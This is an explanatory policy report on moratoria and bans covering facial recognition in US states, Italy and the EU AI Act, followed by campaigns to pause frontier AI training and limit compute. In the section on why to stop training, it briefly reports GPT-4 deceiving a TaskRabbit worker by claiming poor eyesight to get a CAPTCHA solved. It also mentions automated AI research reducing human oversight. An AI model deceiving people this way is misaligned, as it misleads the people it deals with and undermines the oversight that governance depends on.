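The commissioner now decides whether to lift the halt, with no set condition for doing so. A future commissioner could probably lift it without a new study, since the statute requires a report before any authorisation and the state has already published one. In March 2026 four state senators introduced *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), which would ban biometric identification in schools by statute and take the decision away from the commissioner.

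### Italy's public places

In April 2021 six members of Italy's lower house proposed suspending facial recognition cameras in public places. Sensi, Borghi and colleagues (2021), in *Sospensione dell'installazione e dell'utilizzazione di impianti di videosorveglianza*, argued that the systems were spreading despite growing concern about how well they worked and their effect on privacy. Parliament adopted a suspension that December in a decree that also covered matters such as Covid certificates and housing for asylum seekers.

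The text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2021), the official journal, suspends the installation and use of such cameras by public authorities and private parties until legislation on the matter takes effect or until 31 December 2023, whichever comes first. This is the reverse of New York's rule. Parliament did not designate anyone to decide whether a given law met the condition. Violations are subject to fines under existing data-protection law.

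During the suspension, police and other authorities that prevent or prosecute crime could still use the cameras if the Garante, the national privacy regulator, gave a favourable opinion. Courts and prosecutors acting in their judicial role did not need one. The suspension therefore worked more like a licensing rule for police, although it completely barred private users such as supermarkets. The Garante also enforced it against local government, opening an inquiry in November 2022 into the southern city of Lecce, which had announced plans for facial recognition cameras.

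There was still no general law by 2023, so Parliament moved the end date to 31 December 2025. Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 27 febbraio 2026, n. 26* (2026) changed "2025" to "2027", but the change took effect only on 1 March 2026, after the moratorium had expired. For the two months in between, apparently, only ordinary data-protection law restricted shops from scanning customers' faces. The amendment also changed the date in only one paragraph. The special fines are in another paragraph with its own end date, so they may have lapsed even though the prohibition has not.

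The Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of campaign groups including Amnesty International's Italian branch, welcomed the extension as a minimum level of protection, though it wants a total ban. It also complained that nobody outside the police can check what they use, because officials have repeatedly cited state secrecy in response to its information requests.

An Italian decree that took effect on 30 September 2026 allows police to identify people in real time with a judicial authority's permission, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). In the version that ministers approved in August, senior police officers may ask a public prosecutor for permission to use the technology to prevent specific threats or to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking.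 Permission lasts up to fifteen days, can be extended once by the same length, and must specify the area and the people sought, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* reports.

The Garante had endorsed the draft on condition that the government tighten a clause on data that police collect without authorisation. The clause requires police to delete the data unless they obtained it lawfully on "another legal basis". The government approved the decree without listing the cases in which that exception applies.

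It is unclear whether the decree ended the moratorium. The suspension lasts until "legislation on the matter" is in force, and a shop could argue that a law on real-time facial recognition meets that condition. The campaign coalition reads the condition as requiring a comprehensive law, but the word "comprehensive" does not appear in the 2021 text. The decree's subject gives the coalition a better argument. The title of the draft, Governo italiano's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), refers to police work and to civil and criminal liability, and a law on what police may do with live cameras gives shoppers no safeguards against shops. On that reading, the moratorium continues for private businesses until the end of 2027. Parliament did not specify who decides whether the condition has been met, so the Garante or a court will have to rule if somebody installs a system and claims the moratorium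 is over.

### California's body cameras

California's moratorium was set to expire on a fixed date, with no conditions to meet first. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019) added a section to the penal code that barred police, from 1 January 2020, from using facial recognition or other biometric surveillance on body cameras or their footage. Security Today's *California Becomes Third State to Ban Facial Recognition Software* (2019) points out that police could still use it with other cameras. The bill began as a permanent ban, and its supporters accepted an end date to get it passed.

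San Diego's police had been photographing people in the street with phones and tablets to look for matches, but they shut that programme down before the law took effect. Elsewhere, the law mostly banned something police could not yet buy, because Axon had already decided against adding face matching to its body cameras.

A bill to make the rule permanent failed in the state Senate in 2022 after police groups opposed it, and the rule expired on 1 January 2023. A bill introduced in 2023 to restore it also failed to become law. According to that bill's findings, the rule had protected privacy and prevented misidentification while it was in force (California Legislature, 2023). California therefore had no state law to keep out Axon's face-matching product when the company began its Canadian trial in 2025.

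### One condition, two outcomes

Within months of each other, Vermont and Virginia adopted moratoria with almost the same condition for lifting them. Police may not use facial recognition until the legislature passes a statute authorising it, so the ban continues by default and the legislature decides when to end it.

Vermont's moratorium took effect in October 2020 as one section of a wider police reform act. It exempts uses that would be lawful with a drone, so in practice officers generally need a warrant or an emergency. In 2021 legislators added an exception for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children where police already have an image of a victim or suspect. By the end of 2025 they had not passed a general authorisation for police use.

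Virginia passed its moratorium in early 2021 with hardly any opposition, after a newspaper revealed that Norfolk detectives had been using Clearview AI's software without public knowledge. The law took effect that July and covered local and campus police but not the state police. Under its terms, any later authorisation had to keep the system under the local agency's exclusive control and require a search warrant for access to its data, though these conditions could not bind a future legislature.

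In its next session, the legislature passed a 2022 law setting terms for police use of facial recognition. The law took effect exactly one year after the halt began and lets police use the technology for a long list of purposes, including identifying anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime. It prohibits tracking people live in public, and police may not cite a match to obtain a warrant. The software must also have scored at least 98% "true positives" in a NIST test, with "minimal" variation between demographic groups.

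That number is a true-positive rate, so it does not count false matches, the error that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams. The legislature also did not define "minimal". Still, Virginia now regulates police use of the technology, which no state law did before the moratorium. Someone who wanted the pause to produce legislation could call it a success, but it did not permanently end police use of facial recognition.

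### Two city bans

San Francisco's ban of May 2019, the first by a large American city, makes it unlawful for city departments to obtain or use facial recognition. It has no end date and no condition for lifting it. The ban has been in force for more than seven years, although *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches for them, none of which produced a match.

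New Orleans also passed a ban, in December 2020, but reversed it in July 2022. Killings had risen steeply, and the mayor and the police superintendent had asked the council to give detectives the technology back. The council voted 4–2 to allow searches in investigations of violent crime, provided that a supervisor approved each request and the police reported their use to the council. A ban can end as easily as a moratorium if a simple majority is enough to repeal it.

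Those reports showed, according to *Politico*, that police ran fifteen searches between October 2022 and August 2023, nearly all of them for Black suspects. Six searches returned a match, and three of those matches were wrong. In May 2025, *The Washington Post* found that officers had been receiving live alerts on their phones for two years from a private network of facial recognition cameras. The 2022 rules did not provide for these alerts, and the police chief had paused them that April.

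### Proposals that failed

In June 2020, Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition and similar tools until Congress passed a law authorising them.

The sponsors described that law in unusual detail. It would have to name the agencies and purposes, set minimum accuracy rates, including rates by skin colour, gender and age, and provide for audits and the protection of due process and free speech. People could sue over violations, courts could not admit the resulting evidence against them, and states that did not adopt similar limits would lose some federal police grants. This was the most complete moratorium yet drafted for facial recognition. Its only gap, a common one, was that Congress would judge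 whether its own law met the requirements.

Congress never voted on the bill. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but it died in committee both times. Lawmakers revived it in September 2026. The closest federal measure came from the White House budget office, which in March 2024 told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affects people's rights by that December, or stop using it. Each agency judged its own compliance and could grant itself waivers. The Trump administration replaced those rules in 2025 with a similar but looser set.

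A Canadian parliamentary committee recommended a moratorium in October 2022. The government's required reply, early the next year, did not accept one. It pointed instead to existing privacy law and to a bill then before Parliament, which would have rewritten the privacy rules for companies and created Canada's first AI statute. That bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

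In May 2021, the Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, asked federal, state and territory governments to legislate on facial recognition and other biometric technology, and to suspend certain uses until they had done so. The suspension would cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people, and other uses with a high risk to human rights, such as policing.

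No Australian government adopted the proposed moratorium. The federal government continued a general review of privacy law, and in 2023 Parliament passed a statute on the government's own face-matching services. It mostly permits one-to-one checks of a person's claimed identity and does not regulate police use of live facial recognition cameras. As in Canada, the promise of future legislation served as a reason not to pause in the meantime, even though the moratorium had been proposed because of a gap in the law.

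### Did the wording decide the outcome?

| Law | Release condition | Judge | Default | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 | None, only a date | None needed | Lapses | Expired January 2023 |
| Vermont, 2020 | Authorising statute | Legislature | Continues | No general authorisation by the end of 2025 |
| New York, 2020 | Published report, then authorisation | Education commissioner | Continues | Facial recognition barred, other biometrics allowed |
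| Virginia, 2021 | Authorising statute | Legislature | Continues | Permissive rules since July 2022 |
| Italy, 2021 | Legislation on the matter | Not named | Lapses | Extended to end of 2027, new rules for police |

The defaults worked as drafted. California's halt ended because the legislature did nothing, and Italy's lapsed for two months for the same reason. New York's state office was more than a year late with its report, but students stayed protected during the delay. However, a default holds only until legislators change it. Virginia's police needed a legislative majority to end the halt and won one in a single session, so putting the burden on them gave opponents of the technology only twelve months.

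Political support for a moratorium may also influence both whether it expires by default and whether it lasts. California's supporters accepted an expiry date because they lacked the votes for anything longer, and this probably also explains why they could not renew it. If so, the default may have less effect on the outcome than it appears to.

Who judged whether a moratorium's condition had been met seems to have affected the reasoning more than the result. Rosa had to wait for a public report, and she gave reasons that anyone can now dispute. A legislature has no such duty, and any statute it passes meets the condition, however weak the safeguards. But voters can remove legislators, whereas New York's commissioner is appointed. One commissioner's decision about schools is not enough to show that officials are stricter judges than legislators.

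Rising crime is the usual explanation for the reversals. Homicides in the United States rose by nearly 30% in 2020, the largest annual increase on record, and were still high when Virginia and New Orleans changed course in 2022. Killings also rose in New York State, but its halt held, perhaps because it applied to schools. The state's school boards had objected to the halt, but they could not claim with a police department's authority that it was letting murderers go free. Vermont has little violent crime, so its police had a weaker case for asking for a reversal.

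Police lobbying is a somewhat better explanation than crime for the American cases. Police wanted the technology back in Virginia and New Orleans, and police groups fought renewal of the moratorium in California. Killings in New Orleans had fallen by about half from their 2022 level by 2024, yet council members still proposed letting police use live facial recognition in 2025. Italy's Parliament exempted its police, subject to the Garante's approval, and then extended the halt twice.

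## The European Union: from a proposed five-year halt to a qualified prohibition, 2020 to 2026

Nearly two years before Italy suspended facial recognition cameras, the European Union considered a halt across all its member states but dropped the idea within weeks. In 2024 it permanently prohibited police from using live facial recognition, with exceptions that each country can choose to allow.

### The leaked draft of January 2020

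In mid-January 2020 journalists obtained a draft white paper on AI by the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. One option was to ban public authorities and companies from using facial recognition in public spaces "for a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)", according to Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*. The ban would allow time to develop a "sound methodology" for assessing the technology's effects and to find ways to manage the risks.

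The halt was meant to allow time to develop the methodology, but like California's rule on body cameras, it would have lapsed on a fixed date whether or not the work was finished. The draft also suggested exceptions for research and for "security purposes" (Gasparotti and Harta, 2020, *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*). Read broadly, the security exception would have let the police keep using the technology, and the halt would have applied mainly to shops and other businesses.

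In its draft, the Commission warned that a ban "might hamper the development and uptake" of the technology, Fortune (2020) reported, and preferred to make full use of the EU's existing privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A version dated 21 January no longer mentioned a moratorium and instead called for clear criteria on whom mass surveillance systems may identify, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. Mayer Brown (2020), a law firm, links the change to stakeholders' complaints after the leak. However, only a few days passed between the leak and the new version, and the Commission had already argued against the halt in its draft.

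When the Commission published the final white paper in February, its vice-president Margrethe Vestager promised a "broad European debate" about which circumstances, if any, might justify facial recognition. Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, replied that the EU should prevent mass surveillance until it fully understood the effects, according to Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*.

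### Would a long halt have blocked useful work?

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain, welcomed the EU's concern for human rights but called a long moratorium "a terrible idea" in *The Problem With the EU’s Moratorium on Face Recognition* (2020). He argued that five years is a very long time in AI and that much of the technology was unfinished. Software still struggled to follow a person from one camera to the next, recognise someone who had left the frame and returned, and cope when a camera failed. He expected countries that solved these problems to take the lead, and thought the EU might end up licensing the technology from American and Chinese companies.

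The draft largely answers this objection, because it proposed a moratorium on use and suggested exempting research. European laboratories could have studied every problem on Ng's list by working with volunteers. The abilities he listed also make surveillance more powerful. Better tracking across cameras would not have resolved any of the legal objections to the technology, and might have strengthened them.

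The objection is still plausible in a narrower form, because a halt on use would probably have slowed some European development. Companies invest less in products that they cannot sell at home, and Brad Smith of Microsoft said that the only way to improve a technology is to use it, according to Biometric Update's *Google CEO backs facial biometrics moratorium and calls for AI regulation*. But the dependence that Ng feared already existed without a moratorium. Gasparotti and Harta, who shared that worry, noted that non-European companies already dominated the market.

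The industry was divided. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, was open to "a waiting period". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the EU's plan to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do, yet five months later he suspended Microsoft's sales of facial recognition to American police pending a federal law.

A five-year halt starting in early 2020 would have ended in early 2025, about when the eventual prohibition took effect. The EU therefore spent roughly as long writing rules as it had considered halting the technology, which remained in use in the meantime. A halt would also have needed legislation, though, so the EU could not have imposed one immediately in 2020.

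### Proposal, ban and compromise, 2021 to 2023

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its banned practices included, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), "certain" live biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces. Police could still use it to search for victims of crime, respond to terrorism and imminent threats to life, and look for suspects in 32 kinds of offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Each use required a national law and approval from a court or an independent authority. The Commission had already replaced the proposed temporary halt with permanent rules, and later negotiations changed their details more than their structure.

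Two months later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, rejected that structure. Their joint opinion 5/2021 called for a general ban on recognition in public spaces by face, gait, voice or any other physical or behavioural signal, for any purpose. They argued mainly that scanning everyone in a station to find a few people is disproportionate. They added that searching recordings after a political protest, for instance, can be as intrusive as live identification.

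The European Parliament came closest to a conditional moratorium in a resolution of 6 October 2021, which it passed by 377 votes to 248. It wanted a permanent prohibition on recognising people in public by traits such as gait and voice. For facial recognition by police, it asked for a moratorium, with an exception for identifying victims of crime, until four conditions were met:

- Technical standards fully comply with fundamental rights.
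- The results are free of bias and discrimination.
- The law provides strict safeguards against misuse, along with democratic control and oversight.
- Empirical evidence shows that using the technology is necessary and proportionate.

The fourth condition had no equivalent in the list Bachelet had published at the UN a month earlier. An accurate system that achieved nothing, like the one in the London railway trial, would fail it. But the resolution was not binding, and Parliament did not say who would judge whether the four conditions had been met.

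By 14 June 2023, when Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, it had dropped the conditions and wanted an outright ban on live identification in public spaces. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reports that the centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to add exceptions. The form of the law probably encouraged the shift from moratorium to ban, because the AI Act prohibits some practices and regulates others but has no category for temporary bans.

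Parliament needed the agreement of national governments, which wanted exceptions for their police. By November 2023 Parliament was considering allowing limited live identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The two sides reached a deal on 9 December. An investigation described in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* names France as the main force behind the Act's security exemptions, with support from countries including Hungary, Sweden and Italy, which had its own moratorium at the time.

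In return, Parliament won concessions in the final Act, which cut the kinds of offence from 32 to 16, raised the maximum sentence an offence must carry to at least four years, and required an impact assessment. The Act also banned building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, which is how Clearview AI made its product.

| Stage | What would stop | What would permit use | Who decides | If nobody acts |
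|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, January 2020 | Use in public spaces, perhaps except for security | Three to five years pass | None needed | The halt lapses |
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Live use by police | One of three purposes, a national law and approval | A court or independent authority, each time | The prohibition continues |
| Parliament's resolution, October 2021 | Identification by police using faces | Four conditions | Not named | The halt continues |
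| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Live use by anyone | Nothing | Not applicable | The ban continues |
| AI Act, 2024 | Live use by police | One of three narrower purposes, a national law, an impact assessment and approval | A court or independent authority, each time | The prohibition continues |

### Article 5, followed through one search

The prohibition is in Article 5 of the Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. Suppose a nine-year-old girl disappears in a railway station at four in the afternoon, and the police want to compare live footage from the station's cameras with her school photograph. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the search would involve seven steps.

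1. The police check whether the prohibition covers the search. It applies if the system identifies people at a distance without their active involvement, works live or nearly so, watches a place open to the public, and serves a law-enforcement purpose. A station qualifies even if a company owns it. Some countries treat searches for missing people as an administrative matter, and the Commission's guidelines place those searches outside the prohibition and under the GDPR, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Here the police suspect an abduction, so the prohibition applies.
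2. They need one of three exceptions. The first covers missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second covers specific, imminent threats to life or physical safety, and genuine threats of a terrorist attack. The third covers suspects in the 16 listed kinds of crime, which include murder and kidnapping. The girl falls under the first, but the police would need the third to scan for her abductor.
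3. Their country must have passed a law that adopts the exception and sets rules for requests and supervision. Without such a law the search is illegal, however urgent it is.
4. The police must have completed an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, including who will be scanned, what could go wrong and how people can complain. They may reuse one from a similar case. The Act makes no allowance for urgency here, so a force that has never prepared an assessment cannot start. The police must also register the system in an EU database, but in an emergency they can do that afterwards.
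5. A court, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, must approve the search. It needs objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate, and it must confine the search to what is strictly necessary. That might mean one face, one station and a few hours. If the police cannot wait, they may start at once and apply within 24 hours, in this case by four o'clock the next day. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.
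6. When the system flags a child, two trained people should separately confirm the match, according to the guidelines. The police cannot arrest the man holding her hand solely because of the software's output. False alerts should be rare with a single face on the watchlist. The system could still miss her if the photograph is old.
7. The police notify the data-protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. These authorities report every year on how many requests the courts received and how they decided them, and the Commission publishes its own annual report from the combined figures.

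Ireland and Denmark have long-standing opt-outs from EU rules on police cooperation, so the prohibition on live use by police does not bind them. The Act also does not apply to military or national-security uses, though under the guidelines these exclusions should be interpreted narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

For everyone else, the rules are much stricter than those of London's Metropolitan Police, which approves its own deployments. Under Article 5, the force would need outside approval and would have to remove most people from a typical watchlist unless they were suspected of one of the 16 kinds of crime.

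### What became of the release condition

The moratorium in Parliament's 2021 resolution would have ended with a single decision that the technology was safe enough. Article 5 instead sets a permanent prohibition, which a court can lift for a single search. The safeguards that campaigners had wanted as conditions for ending a halt became rules that every deployment must follow.

The Act solves the problem that weakened the UN's calls, because it specifies who judges and what happens if nobody does. But it leaves a technical gap, because a judge who hears a request to search for a missing girl will ask about the girl and is in no position to investigate whether the software makes more mistakes with Black faces than with white ones.

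The Act deals with that question separately, through requirements on accuracy, testing and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a package of amendments dated 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The postponement also covers the rule that two people must confirm a match.

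Police in a country with an enabling law can therefore already use live identification, though the Act's accuracy requirements are at least a year away. In Britain, by contrast, the technical safeguards came first.

### Searches of recordings

If the police search the station's recordings from that afternoon instead of the live video, Article 5 does not apply. Article 26 sets weaker rules for such searches, but the amendments postponed those rules to December 2027 as well.

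Police who use facial recognition to look for a suspect or a convicted person in recordings will need authorisation, but they can request it up to 48 hours late. The authority that grants it need not be independent, as long as a court can review its decisions. The article does not limit searches to listed serious crimes or to crimes with a minimum sentence, so police could use the technology to find a shoplifter. Each search must be linked to a crime, the threat of one or a specific missing person. The article requires authorisation only for searches for suspects and convicts, so it would not require any for a missing person.

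Police also need no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. Comparing a shop camera's image of a thief with a database seems to fit that description, so the lightest rules would cover the kind of search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit. But European police could not lawfully arrest someone based on the match alone.

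Campaigners have proposed a stricter reading of the Act. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argues that police cannot search recordings until their country has updated its laws to meet the Act's conditions, which would amount to a ban in the meantime. EDRi expected those conditions to apply from about mid-2026, so the postponement has weakened the argument.

### Was the purpose of the moratorium fulfilled?

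Supporters of the Act can argue that it achieves the moratorium's purpose. People who asked for a halt until safeguards existed wanted police to stop, legislators to write rules and independent bodies to check compliance, and Article 5 requires all three. The prohibition remains in any country that does nothing, and any country can ban live identification completely. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the overlapping requirements as a deliberate attempt to keep lawful use extremely limited.

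Opponents answer that the Act legalises what they wanted to stop. ARTICLE 19 says negotiators significantly weakened Parliament's 2023 position, and warns that exemptions can undo a ban by permitting a technology where mistakes do most harm, such as in criminal investigations. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, objects to the phrase "specifically targeted individual" because the police can target people who are not suspects, so the Act may provide a legal basis for identifying them.

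The wording of the prohibition also supports the opponents. For every other practice originally listed in Article 5, the Act bans selling the system, putting it into service and using it. For live identification by police, it bans only the use. Companies may sell the systems, and police may buy them and connect them to every camera in a station, so long as they do not switch them on. Police would have to install them in advance to find the missing girl within minutes. Once the equipment is in place, a later parliament could expand its use just by widening the list of permitted purposes. Italy's moratorium guards against this better because it also covers installation.

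The two sides disagree most deeply about whether scanning thousands of people to find one can ever be proportionate. The data-protection authorities thought it could not, and for anyone who agrees with them, a court order cannot make it so. The hardest case for that position is the search for a missing child, since few people would refuse a brief face scan to help find her. Those who accept such searches need to know how often courts refuse them, which the annual reports should eventually show. Authorisation will have become a formality if judges approve thousands of requests and refuse almost none.

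### Practice since February 2025

The first serious dispute arose within weeks, when Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches in March 2025 and let police use facial recognition to identify people who took part. Campaigners said this breached Article 5. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, not one of the serious crimes the Act lists, so live identification would have been illegal. But if the police filmed the crowd and ran the pictures through a database later, they could say they were searching recordings, and the Act imposes no conditions on such searches until December 2027.

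In August 2025 Czech police switched off a facial recognition system they had used at Prague's airport since 2018. Campaigners credited the prohibition in the AI Act, because the country had no law authorizing such use. The rules on prohibited practices became enforceable that month, but about six months later the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them. It described responsibility for enforcement as highly scattered, even within individual countries.

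Governments have started to use the exceptions. According to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026), Italy's decree on live identification took effect amid a flurry of activity across Europe, with the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency monitoring the effects on privacy. In Germany, a parliamentary committee approved a reform of the federal police law in July 2026 that would allow real-time surveillance with AI, according to The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*. The Greens and the Left opposed the bill, which then went to the full parliament for a final debate.

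Italy's version may conflict with Article 5, because Italian police ask a public prosecutor for permission, while the article requires approval from a judicial authority or an independent administrative one. The government can argue that prosecutors qualify because they belong to the judiciary in Italy. However, in a 2021 case about phone records in Estonia, the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve police access to the data. A defendant whom Italian police found with live facial recognition could ask a court to apply the same reasoning.

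The July 2026 amendments left the prohibition on live identification and its exceptions unchanged. They added two prohibitions to Article 5, effective 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission has to keep the article under review, so future amendments could add or remove prohibited practices, and could remove or widen the exceptions for police.

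## From pausing uses to pausing training, 2023 to 2025

EU lawmakers were still negotiating over police cameras when campaigners began asking for a halt before anyone had built the systems they feared. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In October 2025 it asked for an open-ended prohibition on superintelligence.

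### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released the same month. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key actors. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

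Under the proposed pause, companies could keep selling and improving the models they already had. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said the call concerned "a very small pool of actors" and cited Asilomar as a precedent. But the biologists who signed the 1974 letter were giving up their own experiments, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who ran some of the laboratories best placed to train a larger model, did not sign the 2023 letter.

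Six months was also too short for the task. The organisers admitted in their FAQ that the measures they wanted, such as new regulators and a system for tracking computing power, would "undoubtedly take longer". The words "at least" allowed for an extension, but nobody had the authority to order one, and the government moratorium had no set length or condition for ending it. Some signatories mainly wanted to draw attention to the issue. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he had supported the letter to publicise experts' fears and see how people responded, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

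### What the laboratories did

No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April that the company was not training a successor to GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He did not present this as compliance with the letter, which he said lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". But he agreed with parts of it and said OpenAI had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, according to Business Insider. OpenAI had spent that time studying a model it had already trained, whereas the signatories wanted companies to wait before training the next one.

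Google DeepMind was meanwhile developing Gemini, as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) noted. The largest version, announced that December, beat GPT-4 on most of the tests Google reported, so Google was probably doing the kind of training the signatories wanted stopped. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) likened the supposed pause to a starting gun. In July Meta released Llama 2, a model that most people could download and run themselves, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company less than four months after its date. In September Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

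The letter had more effect on public debate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and notes that the White House then obtained safety commitments from companies and Britain called a summit on frontier AI. The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which was only a few months old and alarming people on its own. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the organisers had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios that the British summit was now the best hope for "slowing down" AI. He added that China's approval process for chatbots proved governments could delay releases if they wanted to.

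### From a date to a condition

By then FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had also dropped the fixed term. He wanted companies to stop making models more powerful "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards", according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*. A year later, Aguirre (2024) proposed in *Close the Gates* an indefinite limit on the computation used to train any one model, and wrote that people should perhaps never build AI that surpasses them across the board.

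The one-sentence statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed it, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

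| Term | Letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Release condition | At least six months pass | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Judge of the condition | Not named | Not named |
| Default | The halt lapses when laboratories choose to resume | The halt continues |
| Enforcement | Unspecified verification, with governments as a fallback | Not named, though a prohibition implies a law |

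Because the new condition is open-ended, the halt cannot expire before the safety work is finished. But someone still has to decide which scientists count, how many of them must agree, and how to measure public support. In an FLI poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A sponsor's poll in one country is weak evidence of what people worldwide want, and an AI company could commission a poll with questions worded in its favor.

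In one respect the 2025 statement is less demanding than the letter. The letter's pause applied to anything more powerful than GPT-4, which already existed, so it would have stopped the next generation of models at once. Superintelligence is harder to define. The press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the statement's preamble, as reprinted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to "essentially all" of them. A company could train one model after another while sincerely believing that each would fall short of either definition.

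Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed both texts, says the statement is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement is still a conditional moratorium, and it puts the burden of proof on developers, much as Bachelet's moratorium put it on the police.

### Why stop the training?

A law can forbid police from scanning faces in the street because that is a single, recognisable use. A general-purpose model has many uses. People can use the same model to tutor a child, write software or look for ways to hack it. Even specialised models can be repurposed. FLI's FAQ cites researchers who showed in 2022 that a model built to design medicines could design new biochemical weapons. A moratorium on dangerous uses would have to list them in advance, and officials would then have to find the people violating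 it.

Copying makes those people harder to find. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without its maker's permission. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers, and no regulator could have recalled the copies. Running a model also takes far less equipment than training it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips but could run a copy on about eight. Training is therefore the last stage at which a regulator has only a few large sites to watch.

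Some of the feared harms could also happen before a company releases a model. Thieves could steal the weights, or the company could use a new model for AI research. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* argues that automating such research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and reduce human oversight. A model might even deceive the people testing it. Before GPT-4's release, testers helped it contact a TaskRabbit worker, and it persuaded the worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The episode did no damage, but a rule on commercial use would not have covered it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, therefore want to prevent dangerous training runs instead of relying on oversight of finished models.

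These arguments apply to some dangers more than others. If employers use AI to discriminate against job applicants, a rule on hiring can deal with it whichever model they use. Stopping training makes most sense for harms that nobody could contain or undo afterwards.

### Limiting computing power

A development moratorium applies before there is a model to test, so it needs some way to estimate how capable the model is likely to be. Most proposals use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train it. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Doing that many in a month would require about 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre holds, how fast they work and how long they ran can estimate whether a company has exceeded a limit.

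The difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

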